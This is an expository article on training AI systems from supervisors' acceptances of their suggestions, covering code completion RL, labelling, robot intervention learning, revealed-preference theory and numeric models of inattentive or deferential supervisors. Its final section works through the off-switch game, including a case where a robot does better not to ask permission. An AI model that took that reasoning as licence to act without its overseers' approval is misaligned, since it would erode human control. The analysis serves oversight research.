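# Learning from a supervisor's accepted decisions when acceptance is not preference

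## How systems learn from what a supervisor accepts

Many AI systems make a suggestion and let a person decide whether to accept it. A code editor shows the next few lines in grey, and the programmer presses a key to insert them. A labelling tool fills in its best guess for an annotator to confirm. A robot performs a task while an operator watches, ready to take the controls. The software usually records these decisions, and developers have begun to train on the records so that the system produces more of what people accept.

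The supervisor is the person who can accept, change or refuse such a system's proposals, which may be actions, text, labels or plans. An acceptance is the record that a proposal went through by a click, a signature or a keystroke.

Acceptances are easy to collect because people produce them while doing their own work. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub's policy has allowed it to train the models behind Copilot, its coding assistant, on the outputs that individual subscribers accept or modify, unless they opt out. But people accept outputs for many reasons, and the log entry is the same whether a programmer accepted a line because she read it and it was right or because the last forty were right and she had stopped reading.

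### The learning cycle

The details differ from product to product, but the cycle runs roughly like this:

1. The system reads the situation (the open file, the scan, the camera image) and makes a proposal.
2. The supervisor accepts it, changes it, refuses it or does nothing.
3. The software logs the response together with the proposal and its context.
4. The developers' code turns the log entry into something that a training algorithm can use. This may be a label, such as 1 for accepted and 0 for refused. It may be a reward, a number that the algorithm adjusts the model to increase, or a passage of text for the model to imitate.
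5. The algorithm updates the model, the developers release the new version, and the new version starts making proposals.

Supervisors respond only to what the current version of a system shows them, so each version affects the data that trains the next. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at JetBrains, which makes programming editors. The team trains small classifiers that decide when to request a code suggestion and which suggestions to hide. To gather data for new classifiers, they had to switch the old ones off, because a log of suggestions that had already passed a filter would have given them biased labels. Supervisors also adapt to the system. One classifier blocked around 20% of the requests that reached it, but the number of suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues attribute the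 difference to users changing how they worked with the tool, which created more occasions for a suggestion.

### The forms an acceptance takes

The simplest form of acceptance is an approval click. *Review and revert agent changes*, a guide to Microsoft's VS Code editor, describes Keep and Undo buttons beside each change an AI agent has made to a file. Permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, require a similar click before the agent acts. In code completion, the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing Tab, often several times a minute.

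Signing a pre-filled label is slower and more formal. The annotator or clinician opens a form in which the system has already entered an answer, and submitting the form counts as agreeing with everything they left unchanged.

Other acceptances are tacit, meaning that the developer infers them when the supervisor does not intervene. If someone asks a writing assistant for an email, fixes the greeting and sends the rest unchanged, the software may count every untouched sentence as approved. By the same reasoning, an operator who watches a robot arm and leaves the controls alone has approved its movements.

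The older way of collecting human judgements is to pay people to compare two answers to the same question and say which is better. Judging is the paid rater's whole task, and choosing one answer takes no more effort than choosing the other. A supervisor at work usually sees one proposal, and the alternative is whatever they would have to write or do themselves. Judging it also interrupts their own work, such as shipping code or getting through a patient list. The difference is one of degree, since paid raters also get bored and cut corners. Paying raters is also expensive, which is why *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposed learning from ordinary users' edits instead.

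### What can lie behind an acceptance

A developer wants to learn the supervisor's considered preference from the record. This is what the supervisor would choose after examining the proposal by their own standards, if refusing were as easy as accepting. These conditions may never be met, because busy supervisors don't examine everything and refusing is seldom as easy as accepting. Developers therefore usually have to infer a considered preference rather than observe it.

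Deference means accepting a decision because the supervisor trusts the system more than their own judgement. For example, a trainee radiologist might see nothing on a scan but sign the system's finding of a nodule because the system is usually right. This may well be sensible, but the signature adds no information to the system's conclusion, so a model that trains on it is training on its own output.

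Fatigue means that a supervisor pays less attention to each proposal as proposals accumulate. A supervisor who reads the first permission request of the day will only glance at the three-hundredth.

Workflow pressure is the pressure to accept in order to avoid the burdens of refusing, such as lost time, paperwork or missed quotas. If an annotator must write a justification to overrule a label but only has to press Enter to confirm it, some wrong labels will stand even though the annotator noticed them.

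The attention rate, *a*, is the share of proposals the supervisor examines. The default response is what the supervisor does with the rest. A supervisor with *a* = 0.6 whose default is to accept lets four in ten proposals through without examining them.

There are also ways to check whether the supervisor is examining proposals. A planted error is a proposal made wrong on purpose to see whether the supervisor refuses it. The catch rate is the share of wrong proposals that the supervisor refuses. Acceptances can also be compared with unassisted decisions, which the supervisor makes without seeing the system's proposal.

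### Cursor's Tab model

The company Cursor makes an AI code editor whose Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit every time they type a character or move the cursor, which comes to over 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays the prediction, and the programmer can press Tab to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain), which Cursor published in September 2025, gives an unusually clear account of how the company turned those key presses into a training signal.

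Cursor's Tab model was making too many bad suggestions. One known remedy is a separate filter, which GitHub Copilot used. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that Copilot computed a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to learn when not to make a suggestion, so it used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm makes well-rewarded outputs more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely.

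In the simplified reward that Jackson and colleagues published, an accepted suggestion earns +0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The expected reward is positive exactly when *p*, the chance of acceptance, is above 0.25, so a model that maximises it will show a suggestion in that case and otherwise show nothing. For any threshold *t*, the corresponding rewards are 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a rejection. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, since it also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the file and suggesting more.

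The training method is a policy gradient. The model draws its suggestions at random from a probability distribution, the users respond, and the algorithm shifts the distribution towards the suggestions that earned more. The mathematics holds only if the suggestions came from the version of the model now in training. After every update the old responses are out of date, and Cursor has to put the new version in front of users to get fresh ones. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. (Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, its coding agent, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe.)

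The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests held steady, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer to reject, which is an improvement for anyone who finds unwanted suggestions distracting. Neither figure measures whether the accepted code was correct, or whether programmers had read it when they pressed Tab.

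### The same arithmetic with some reflexes in it

Suppose that programmers accept 20% of suggestions by reflex, pressing Tab before they have taken in the text, and properly examine the other 80%. The 20% is hypothetical; Jackson and colleagues give no estimate. In the terms above, the attention rate is 0.8 and the default response is to accept. Write *q* for the chance that a programmer who examines a suggestion accepts it. The chance of acceptance that enters the reward is then

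*p* = 0.2 + 0.8*q*.

Cursor's formula was meant to hold back any suggestion with less than a 25% chance of being accepted. With these reflexive acceptances in the data, *p* reaches 0.25 once *q* is 6.25%, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.25. The model's expected reward is then zero for showing a suggestion that an attentive programmer would refuse fifteen times out of sixteen.

In a batch of 100 such suggestions, programmers accept 20 by reflex, accept 5 after examining them, and refuse 75. The rewards total 25 × 0.75 − 75 × 0.25 = 0. If only the 80 examined suggestions counted, the total would be 5 × 0.75 − 75 × 0.25 = −15, and the model would learn to stop showing such suggestions.

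The required quality falls quickly as the reflex share rises:

| Share accepted by reflex | Considered acceptance at which the 25% threshold is met |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 5% | 21.1% |
| 10% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 6.25% |
| 25% | 0% |

At 25% the reflexes alone meet the threshold, and the reward no longer penalises any suggestion, however bad.

The calculation assumes that unread suggestions are accepted. In a code editor they may mostly be ignored, because a programmer can ignore grey text by continuing to type. If the default is to ignore, then *p* = 0.8*q*, and a suggestion needs a considered acceptance rate of 31.25% before the model will show it. The model then shows too few suggestions rather than too many. Real programmers presumably accept some unread suggestions and ignore others. De Moor and colleagues report that JetBrains users accept about 31% of the suggestions they see, so reflex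 acceptances there cannot exceed 31% of the suggestions shown, a limit consistent with every row of the table.

If a reflex affected all suggestions equally, their order would also stay the same, because *p* would still rise with *q* and the better suggestion would still earn more, though the threshold would be wrong. But reflexes probably do not affect all suggestions equally. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the original Copilot aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, and that focusing heavily on this number could wrongly favour a large volume of short, simple suggestions. GitHub does not attribute this to reflexes, and short suggestions are also easier to check and more often right. But if people accept short suggestions more readily by reflex, a reward for acceptance will favour them even when they are no better.

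Reflexes probably also vary between people. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 66,329 logged suggestions at a large technology company. The most important predictors of acceptance in their model were the editor version and the share of past suggestions that the same developer had accepted. A developer's past acceptance rate would predict well if some people accept out of habit, or if some people do the kind of work that the tool is good at, and we can't tell these explanations apart from the log. The editor version is a stand-in for the version of the underlying model, so it may partly reflect the quality of the suggestions.

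### Deciding what a response meant

Software that records whether a suggestion was accepted or rejected needs a rule for deciding which occurred. The team behind RLinf, an open-source framework for reinforcement learning, had to define this rule explicitly when they imitated Cursor's method. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how they modified an editor plugin to report an acceptance if the user presses Tab, and a rejection if the user makes some other edit or ten seconds pass without a Tab.

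On long suggestions, the ten-second limit can count the most careful readers' responses as rejections and the least careful readers' as acceptances. A programmer who needs twelve seconds to read a suggestion and be sure of it is logged as rejecting it, as is one who stopped to answer the phone. A colleague who presses Tab after half a second without reading is logged as accepting. A thirty-second limit would produce different rewards from the same behaviour. How much this matters in practice is still unknown, because RLinf's published results came from another AI model, rather than real users, scoring the completions from 0 to 10.

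One JetBrains project treats ignored suggestions in two ways, each defensible for its purpose. When de Moor and colleagues train their classifiers, they count a suggestion the programmer ignores as a negative example, just like one dismissed with the escape key. When they measure how often users cancel suggestions, they exclude cases where the programmer just kept typing, because they consider an explicit cancellation more likely to indicate frustration.

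One editor treats ten seconds of inaction as a rejection, but VS Code can keep AI edits that the user never explicitly accepted. Staging a file, which means marking it for the next commit, automatically keeps any AI edits in it that are still awaiting review. One type of session also has an optional countdown that keeps pending edits unless the user stops it, though VS Code's *AI settings reference* lists it as off by default. These features are conveniences for the user, and the documentation does not present them as training signals. Still, a log of kept edits would mix these edits with ones that somebody had read and approved, unless it also recorded how each edit came to be kept.

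A convention in robotics, used in *RLIF* (2023), is to derive the reward from when an expert intervenes, penalising only the behaviour that led up to a takeover. This works best if people step in whenever the robot acts poorly. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with eight participants who supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. The study trained reference models to estimate how good each action was. By these estimates, the robot's actions were about equally good at the moments when people intervened and the moments when they did not. People instead took over after the robot had made no progress, or had lost ground, for a while. The pilot study was small, but it suggests that not intervening means roughly that the task is still progressing, and that operators let a clumsy action pass during a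 successful stretch.

Developers who train a system on edited text have to decide what the unedited part means. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, built a system for programmers at Tencent Cloud that records the code on either side of the cursor when it makes a suggestion, then monitors the code between those two sections. When the programmer moves to another file or alters the surrounding code, the system takes whatever is now between them as the correct answer, and another AI model trims it to a suitable length for training. Dong and colleagues call this code "irrefutable ground truth", reasoning that professionals will verify it because they are responsible for the outcome. Over five months of work on the system, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. However, moving to another file is weak evidence that a programmer has verified the code, since programmers often accept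 a snippet and put off checking it until later, as de Moor and colleagues note. The higher acceptance rate doesn't show that they verified it either, because the rate also counts suggestions accepted without checking. *Echo* acknowledges part of this problem, noting that the code left behind may be a developer's temporary compromise.

The writing assistant that Gao and colleagues designed guesses what style the user wants, writes in that style, and treats the user's edits as a penalty. If the user changes little or nothing, the system stores its guess as the user's preference and reuses it for similar documents. In their experiments, GPT-4 played the user. It first checked whether each text met a preset preference and edited only if it did not. That simulated user has an attention rate of 1, so when it makes no edits, it has approved the text. If a person sent a text without reading it, the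 system would store its guess in the same way.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that the same edit can serve as a preference for the new text over the old, as a label giving the right answer, or as a cost. They prove that the corresponding learning methods have different strengths depending on the user, the data and the model. These uses also give different results when the user changes nothing. The unchanged text gets a perfect score when edits are treated as a cost, and it trains the model to repeat what it just wrote when used as a label. The model learns nothing from it as a preference, because the old and new texts are identical.

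## When an acceptance is evidence of preference

Developers who train on accepted code, labels or robot movements infer that supervisors prefer what they accept. This inference is often correct, but it depends on several premises, each of which can be false.

### From "accepted" to "preferred"

Suppose a coding agent proposes to fix a failing test by retrying a network request three times. The programmer clicks Keep, and the developers' training code stores the change as something she prefers. Her click is evidence of that preference only if five things are true.

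1. She examined the proposal. She read the change itself and did not stop at the agent's summary of it.
2. She judged it by her own standards. If she thinks retries hide faults but assumes the agent knows best, her click only repeats the agent's opinion.
3. She could have refused at no greater cost. An hour before a release, she may keep a fix she dislikes because refusing it means writing another one.
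4. She had a real alternative in view. If all she could see was a failing test, she has shown that she prefers retries to a failing test.
5. What she accepted is what the system generalises from. She accepted retries for one request in one script, and the system may learn to add them everywhere.

A supervisor's choice is a considered preference if she examined the proposal, judged it by her own standards, and could have refused it as easily as she accepted it. The other two premises concern what she compared the proposal with and how far the result extends, and they can fail even when these conditions hold. For example, there may be a better fix, correcting a timeout on the server, that neither she nor the agent thought of. She would have refused the proposed retries if she had seen both fixes. The log contains only the one proposal, and nobody recorded what she compared it with.

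Or perhaps the agent's change also renamed a variable. She didn't care about the new name, but rewarding the whole change reinforces the renaming as much as the retries. She may also have accepted the retries only because the script would run once.

These errors do not average out in a large log, because trust, deadlines and poor alternatives mostly push supervisors towards accepting. More data therefore gives the developer a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Even if all five premises hold, the developer learns only that, for this script, the supervisor prefers this change to the alternative she had in mind.

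### Revealed preference and Sen's objection

The best-developed case for inferring preferences from actions is revealed preference theory, originated by the economist Paul Samuelson. According to the encyclopedia article *Revealed Preference*, he developed it because an observer can see what a shopper buys but not what she prefers. Suppose she pays £50 for one basket of goods when she could have had another for £45. She presumably values the cheaper basket less, since she gave up both that basket and £5 in change. Laffont (2018), in *Revelation of Preferences*, states the general rule that a rational consumer must value any cheaper basket less than the one they chose.

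This argument works well for shopping. The shopper spends her own money and has to live with the result, and an observer can tell from the prices which other baskets she could have afforded. The theory is also testable. Its weak axiom, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, is that someone who chooses X when Y is available will never choose Y over X when both are available. Economists can check this by following the same households as prices change. A lecture at the IFS, a British economic research institute, defends the method as a powerful test of rationality that also yields tight bounds on how demand responds to prices.

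Acceptances share some of these strengths. Unlike a paid rater, who never again sees the worse of two answers after picking it, a programmer who keeps bad code may have to debug it next week. When the proposal is one short line in a language the programmer knows, and she can dismiss it by continuing to type, her acceptance is probably about as good evidence of preference as a purchase.

The weak axiom is much less useful here, because in a typical log the supervisor sees each proposal once, and her only alternative is to refuse it. She could violate the axiom only if she faced the same two options at least twice. If she never does, her clicks will always fit a ranking that puts everything she accepted above refusing and everything she refused below it, even if she accepted every proposal without reading it.

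Amartya Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, argued that a choice reveals a preference only if we assume something about why the person made it. His example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose both follow a code of never confessing. An observer who infers their preferences from their behaviour will conclude that each would rather stay silent, perhaps out of concern for the other, but each may care only about his own sentence and be following the code anyway.

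In discussing Sen's later work, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a smaller example, a dinner guest named Erna. Offered the last apple in the bowl or nothing, she politely takes nothing. Had there been an orange as well, she would have taken the apple. Her choices look inconsistent, since adding an orange she doesn't take should not make her want the apple, but they make sense once we know she considers it rude to take the last piece of fruit. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

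People may accept something to avoid the consequences of refusing, just as they may accept it out of politeness. *Private and Public Preferences* considers someone who joins a riot against the government. His joining shows, trivially, that he would rather riot than not, but it doesn't show that he wants a new government, since he may simply think it dangerous to stay out. Similarly, a programmer who clicks Keep before a deadline would rather click Keep than not, but her click doesn't establish whether she likes the code.

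Some economists reply that Sen's critique of revealed preference theory misses the point, because in the modern version of the theory a preference is only a summary of a person's choices and implies nothing about their motives. Hédoin assesses this reply in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'* and finds that Sen's critique still holds outside consumer choice and markets. Beck (2024) goes further in *The specter of revealed preference theory*, arguing that the recent philosophical defences of the theory all fail.

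Which notion of preference a developer needs depends on what the data are for. The thinner notion of preference is enough to predict which suggestions people will accept, and Cursor's published reward requires only the probability of acceptance. To infer a considered preference from the log, the developer also needs a theory of how the conditions at the time affected the choice.

### A choice model with a default

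One such theory comes from work in economics on rational inattention, which assumes that people direct their attention where it is worthwhile. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) models a person who can study her options before choosing. Studying lowers her overall payoff in proportion to how much it reduces her uncertainty, or roughly to the number of yes-or-no questions she would have to ask. She decides how much to learn and what to learn about, then chooses an option.

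They proved that the best strategy leads to choices that follow a particular formula. When the only options are to accept and to refuse, it reduces to

log-odds of acceptance = *k* × (value gain) + default log-odds.

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of accepting to the chance of refusing. Zero means an even chance, and +3 means odds of about 20 to 1 in favour.

The value gain is how much better things go for the supervisor, by her own standards, if this proposal goes through than if she refuses it. It is negative for a proposal she ought to refuse.

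The factor *k* measures how strongly the value gain affects the decision. It is 1 divided by the unit cost of information, so it is high for a one-line change with an obvious meaning and low for a thousand-line change in unfamiliar code. Doubling every payoff has the same effect on choices as halving the unit cost of information, because the supervisor looks harder when more depends on the answer. In 2026, Zhu, Katt and Kaski built a model for proposals that are hard to evaluate.

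The default log-odds describe how she leans before she has looked at this proposal. They depend on what she expects from the system and how hard it is to check, but not on the proposal's merit. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun reached a formula of the same form in their work on bounded rationality, but they take the default as given, while Matějka and McKay derive the default from the person's expectations.

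If *k* × gain is −1 for a proposal, a supervisor with no default would accept it 27% of the time. Suppose she instead has a default of +3, which on its own would lead her to accept 95% of proposals. The sum is then +2, and she accepts 88% of the time. A learning algorithm that assumes a default of zero converts 88% to a log-odds of +2 and attributes all of it to value. It therefore estimates *k* × gain as +2, which has the wrong sign. The developer then trains the system to make more proposals of a kind that the supervisor would refuse if she examined them.

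Algorithms that learn rewards from people usually assume a zero default. They model people's choices with a Boltzmann distribution, in which the chance of picking an option grows exponentially with its value and depends on nothing else. With two options, this is the formula above without its last term. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, criticise the field for treating people as noisy but unbiased, when real feedback depends on the person and the setting, and changes with the person's energy and motivation.

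The assumption is reasonable in some settings. Matějka and McKay show that the defaults cancel when the person has no reason to distinguish the options in advance. This condition fits a paid rater comparing two answers in random order fairly well, but it fits the choice between Accept and Refuse badly, because a supervisor who has worked with a system for a month knows which button is usually right.

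A high default need not be a sign of carelessness, either. Suppose 80% of a system's proposals are good, and *k* × gain is +2 for a good one and −2 for a bad one. Under Matějka and McKay's equations, the supervisor accepts 89% of proposals overall, including 98% of the good ones and 53% of the bad ones. This is the best use of her time, given the effort checking takes. If the system improves so that more than 88% of its proposals are good, her best strategy is to accept everything without looking, and her acceptances then carry no information.

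Workflow pressure adds to the value gain, because accepting saves the supervisor the extra time that refusing would take. Suppose *k* = 1, the default is zero, the proposal has a gain of −1, and accepting it brings a time saving of 3. The log-odds are −1 + 3 = +2, and she again accepts 88% of the time, though here she may know that the proposal is poor. Making proposals easier for her to examine would not lower that rate. Doubling *k* raises the log-odds to +4 and her acceptance rate to 98%, because she sees even more clearly that refusing isn't worth the time.

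The same 88% acceptance rate can therefore come from a supervisor who likes the proposal, accepts by default, or is avoiding paperwork. The difficulty is general, and there are proofs that behaviour alone is not enough to determine preference.

### How much one acceptance is worth

In a simpler model, the supervisor examines a share *a* of proposals, chosen without regard to their quality, and accepts all the others. A proposal is good if her considered preference would be to accept it, and bad otherwise. Of the proposals she examines, she accepts 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones.

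If the supervisor examines every proposal, a good one is 9.5 times as likely to be accepted as a bad one (0.95 / 0.10). If she examines only 15%, the other 85% are accepted regardless of quality. The chance of acceptance is then 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.95 = 0.9925 for a good proposal and 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.865 for a bad one, so the ratio falls to 1.15.

Here is what happens to 1,000 proposals, of which 800 are good:

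| | She examines all (*a* = 1) | She examines 15% (*a* = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Good, accepted | 760 | 794 |
| Bad, accepted | 20 | 173 |
| Good, refused | 40 | 6 |
| Bad, refused | 180 | 27 |
| Share of accepted proposals that are good | 97% | 82% |
| Share of refused proposals that are bad | 82% | 82% |

A developer who knew these figures would put the chance that a proposal is good at 80% before seeing the supervisor's response. An acceptance from the attentive supervisor raises that to 97%, but one from the inattentive supervisor raises it only to 82%, which is hardly worth recording. About sixteen independent acceptances of the same proposal from the inattentive supervisor would provide as much evidence as one from the attentive supervisor.

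A bad proposal is 18 times as likely to be refused as a good one (0.90 / 0.05). This ratio is the same in both columns because supervisors in this model refuse only proposals they have examined. Inattention therefore makes refusals rarer but no less reliable. The attentive supervisor refuses 220 proposals and the inattentive one refuses 33. Each of those 33 refusals carries as much evidence as about 21 of her acceptances.

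The log-odds model gives a similar result. With a default of +3, a supervisor accepts 98% of proposals when *k* × gain is +1 and 88% when it is −1. Acceptance is therefore only 1.1 times as likely for the better proposals as for the worse ones, while refusal is 6.6 times as likely for the worse ones. With a default of zero, both ratios are 2.7.

This asymmetry shrinks quickly if supervisors also refuse some proposals without reading them. Suppose the supervisor who examines 15% of proposals accepts 90% of the rest unread and refuses the other 10%. The chance of refusal becomes 0.085 + 0.0075 = 0.0925 for a good proposal and 0.085 + 0.135 = 0.22 for a bad one, so the ratio drops from 18 to 2.4. Even if she refuses only 2% of the unread proposals, it drops to about 6. If she refuses all of them, her acceptances become the stronger evidence, favouring "good" by 9.5 to 1, while her refusals favour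 "bad" by only 1.15 to 1.

In some products, people often refuse by reflex. RLinf's plugin could not distinguish typing straight past a grey suggestion from refusing it, and someone who blocks every permission request from an unfamiliar tool has refused them all without judging any. Whether a developer should give refusals extra weight therefore depends partly on which button people press when they aren't reading.

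The strength of the evidence also depends on the assumption that attention has nothing to do with quality. Supervisors may look harder at proposals that seem odd. If the supervisor examines 60% of the bad proposals and 10% of the good ones, an acceptance favours "good" by about 2.2 to 1, even though she examines only a fifth of proposals overall. But some bad proposals look especially convincing. If she examines 5% of the bad ones and 15% of the good ones, an acceptance is almost no evidence of quality (1.04 to 1), and a refusal favours "bad" by 6 to 1 rather than 18 to 1.

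The two models also make different predictions about serious errors. When attention is all or nothing, a supervisor who examines 15% of proposals lets through at least 85% of them, even if they are disastrous. In the log-odds model, a proposal can be bad enough to overcome the default. With a default of +3 and *k* × gain at −6, she accepts only 5% of the time. Which model is more accurate probably depends on whether a disaster is visible at a glance. A command to delete a database may stand out in a permission prompt, but a subtle error in a dosage table won't.

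### Robots that count non-intervention as approval

A robot's supervisor spends most of the time not intervening, so roboticists have had to decide how to interpret this inaction. In *Learning from Interventions* (2020), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues proposed treating it as a judgement that the robot's behaviour is good enough. They assumed that the supervisor considers some range of situations and actions acceptable, leaves the robot alone while it stays within that range, and takes over as soon as the robot leaves it.

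This inference is more cautious than "accepted, therefore preferred". Spencer and colleagues assume only that the expert's inaction means the robot's behaviour cleared a threshold, even if the expert would have acted differently.

They tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car, with a human expert ready to take the controls. The software split each run into segments, labelling the last 15 steps before a takeover (about three metres of driving) as bad and everything the car had done before that as good enough. It stored the expert's own steering as an example to follow. From this data the car learned to assign a cost to each possible manoeuvre. The cost had to be below a threshold for the good-enough steps, above it for the bad ones, and lower for what the expert did than for any other manoeuvre in the same situation. The car then drove by choosing the manoeuvre with the lowest cost.

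The most important comparison is with HG-DAgger, an earlier method that learns only from the expert's steering. On a sharp right turn, both methods learned to avoid collisions, and HG-DAgger needed fewer expert steps, 223 against 311. But its car weaved, scoring 0.022 on a measure of jerkiness, compared with 0.014 for the car that also learned from non-intervention and 0.011 for the human. People steer abruptly when they are rescuing a car from a wall, and HG-DAgger had little else to imitate because it discarded the uneventful stretches, which contained the smooth driving.

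So non-intervention did carry information, but under conditions that favored the inference. The expert watched short runs of 50 to 70 steps and could easily take over the toy-sized car at any time. The experimenters had also told the expert to intervene as consistently as possible, based on collisions and jerky steering, so the expert's standards came partly from them. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that supervising this way still requires alertness.

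They also simulated experts with different thresholds for intervening. An expert who tolerated almost anything provided no corrections or demonstrations, and the learner failed to learn. A supervisor who has stopped watching would look much the same in the data. Each error that supervisor misses falls in a stretch labelled good enough, so the log appears to contain more approval as supervision gets worse.

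Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) tested an erratic expert in a follow-up, *Expert Intervention Learning*. They used a racing game in which the expert was a neural network that often gave very different scores to similar-looking situations, so it labelled some bad situations good and some good ones bad. The learner improved quickly at first and then plateaued. HG-DAgger also plateaued, although it doesn't learn from non-intervention, so false approvals can't be the whole explanation. An expert who takes over at erratic times also provides a poor set of corrections.

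*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) observes that people tend to take over when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck in the task, and hand back control once the robot is through. Its learning method gives extra weight to these interventions. If people supervise this way, a long stretch without a takeover may only show that this part of the task was easy.

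Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people step in when progress stalls, which conflicts with the assumption that an expert takes over as soon as the robot leaves the good-enough range. The finding also means that a good or bad label on a single step is more precise than the judgement behind it. To check their account, they built a simulated supervisor that usually intervenes after a lack of progress, and used it to rank six learning algorithms. Its ranking matched the one from tests with real people, and it agreed with those tests better than the older kind of simulated supervisor, which reacts to individual bad actions. Six algorithms is a small sample, but the result suggests that methods tuned on the older kind may have been tuned to the wrong behaviour.

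The corrections were also less reliable than earlier methods had assumed. People acted less effectively when they took over than when they demonstrated the task from the start. The robot's final policy often favoured actions that differed from the corrections but were worth at least as much. This was apparently because the person had another way of doing the task in mind, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. A takeover is good evidence that something was going wrong, but weaker evidence that the person's next action was the best available.

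Teegavarapu and colleagues changed the learning method accordingly. Their robot gets a reward for completing the task and a bonus for steps taken during a human correction, but nothing for being left alone. The bonus encourages the robot to explore what the person tried without copying it exactly. The robot keeps two estimates of value so that the bonus does not also reward the behaviour that led the person to take over. In simulation and on real robots, this method achieved success rates 10–50% higher than competing ones.

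The method can ignore non-intervention because it has another source of information about success. A robot's software can often check whether the object ended up in the right place, but the developer of a writing assistant usually has no such check.

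## Accepting because the system is trusted

A supervisor who defers to a system leaves the same record as one who agrees with its proposal. The two differ in what they would have done if the system had proposed something else.

The trainee radiologist in the earlier example sees nothing on the scan but signs the system's finding of a nodule. She would have signed "clear" just as readily, so her signature depends on the system's output and not on the scan. A colleague who can see the nodule agrees with the finding and would have objected if the system had called the scan clear.

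Anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first suggestion, falls between the two. Suppose the colleague would have measured the nodule at 9 mm unaided, but she sees the system's figure of 6 mm on the form, takes her own measurement and enters 7. She used her own judgement, but the system's figure influenced it. A developer who counts her 7 as an independent check on the 6 will overestimate the system's accuracy.

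Deference can be wise or unwise. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) uses the term automation bias for people's tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. The trainee shows this bias if she signs even though an older scan, open on her other screen, shows that the spot is a scar. Her reliance is justified if she has compared the system's findings with biopsy results for a year and found that it is more accurate than she is on small nodules. The difference matters a great deal to the patient, but a developer can learn no more from this one signature in one case than in the other, because in both she has repeated the system's conclusion.

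### Two judges who agree

Suppose two judges answer a yes-or-no question, with no reason beforehand to favour either answer. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so they agree in 68% of cases. When they agree, they are right 64/68 of the time, or 94%.

If the second judge copies the first, they always agree, and they are right 80% of the time. Anyone who takes the matching answers for two opinions will be 94% confident when they should be 80% confident. Partial copying gives results in between:

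| Share of answers the second judge copies | How often the judges agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 94% |
| 25% | 76% | 89% |
| 50% | 84% | 86% |
| 90% | 97% | 81% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% |

Agreement becomes more common as it becomes less informative, so a developer who watches only the acceptance rate would think the system was steadily improving. Adding judges doesn't help if they all copy the same suggestion. Five judges who independently give the same answer are right 99.9% of the time, but five who copied one suggestion are still right only 80% of the time.

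The hard case is a supervisor who is right to defer. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time and she is right 80% of the time, again with independent mistakes. If she formed her own opinions, the system would be right in 83% of the cases where they disagreed. She therefore does best to accept everything, which makes 95% of the decisions correct. Insisting on her own answer whenever she disagreed would lower that to 80%.

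But her own opinion would have been useful to the developer, had she formed one. She would have agreed with the system in 77% of cases, and its answer would be right in 99% of those. In the other 23%, it would be right only 83% of the time, and the developer could have sent those cases to a specialist. Because she accepts every answer, the developer can only treat each one as 95% likely to be right. She could give the developer her opinion and still follow the system by recording her own judgement before seeing its answer.

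### A robot that asks permission

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a thought experiment about whether a robot would let a person turn it off. It is also a good model of acceptance. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain what she values. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0 to her, and the action may be worth more or less.

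Say the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of +2. If the robot asks first and she permits the action only when it is good for her, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = +6. The robot also learns from her permission that the action is worth +10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a human who decides this way is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad for her.

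Now suppose she trusts the robot and permits whatever it plans. Waiting is then worth +2, the same as acting without asking. The robot thought there was a 60% chance that the action was good, and her permission should not change that estimate. If she mostly trusts it but switches it off one time in ten for no particular reason, waiting is worth only +1.8, and the robot would do better not to ask.

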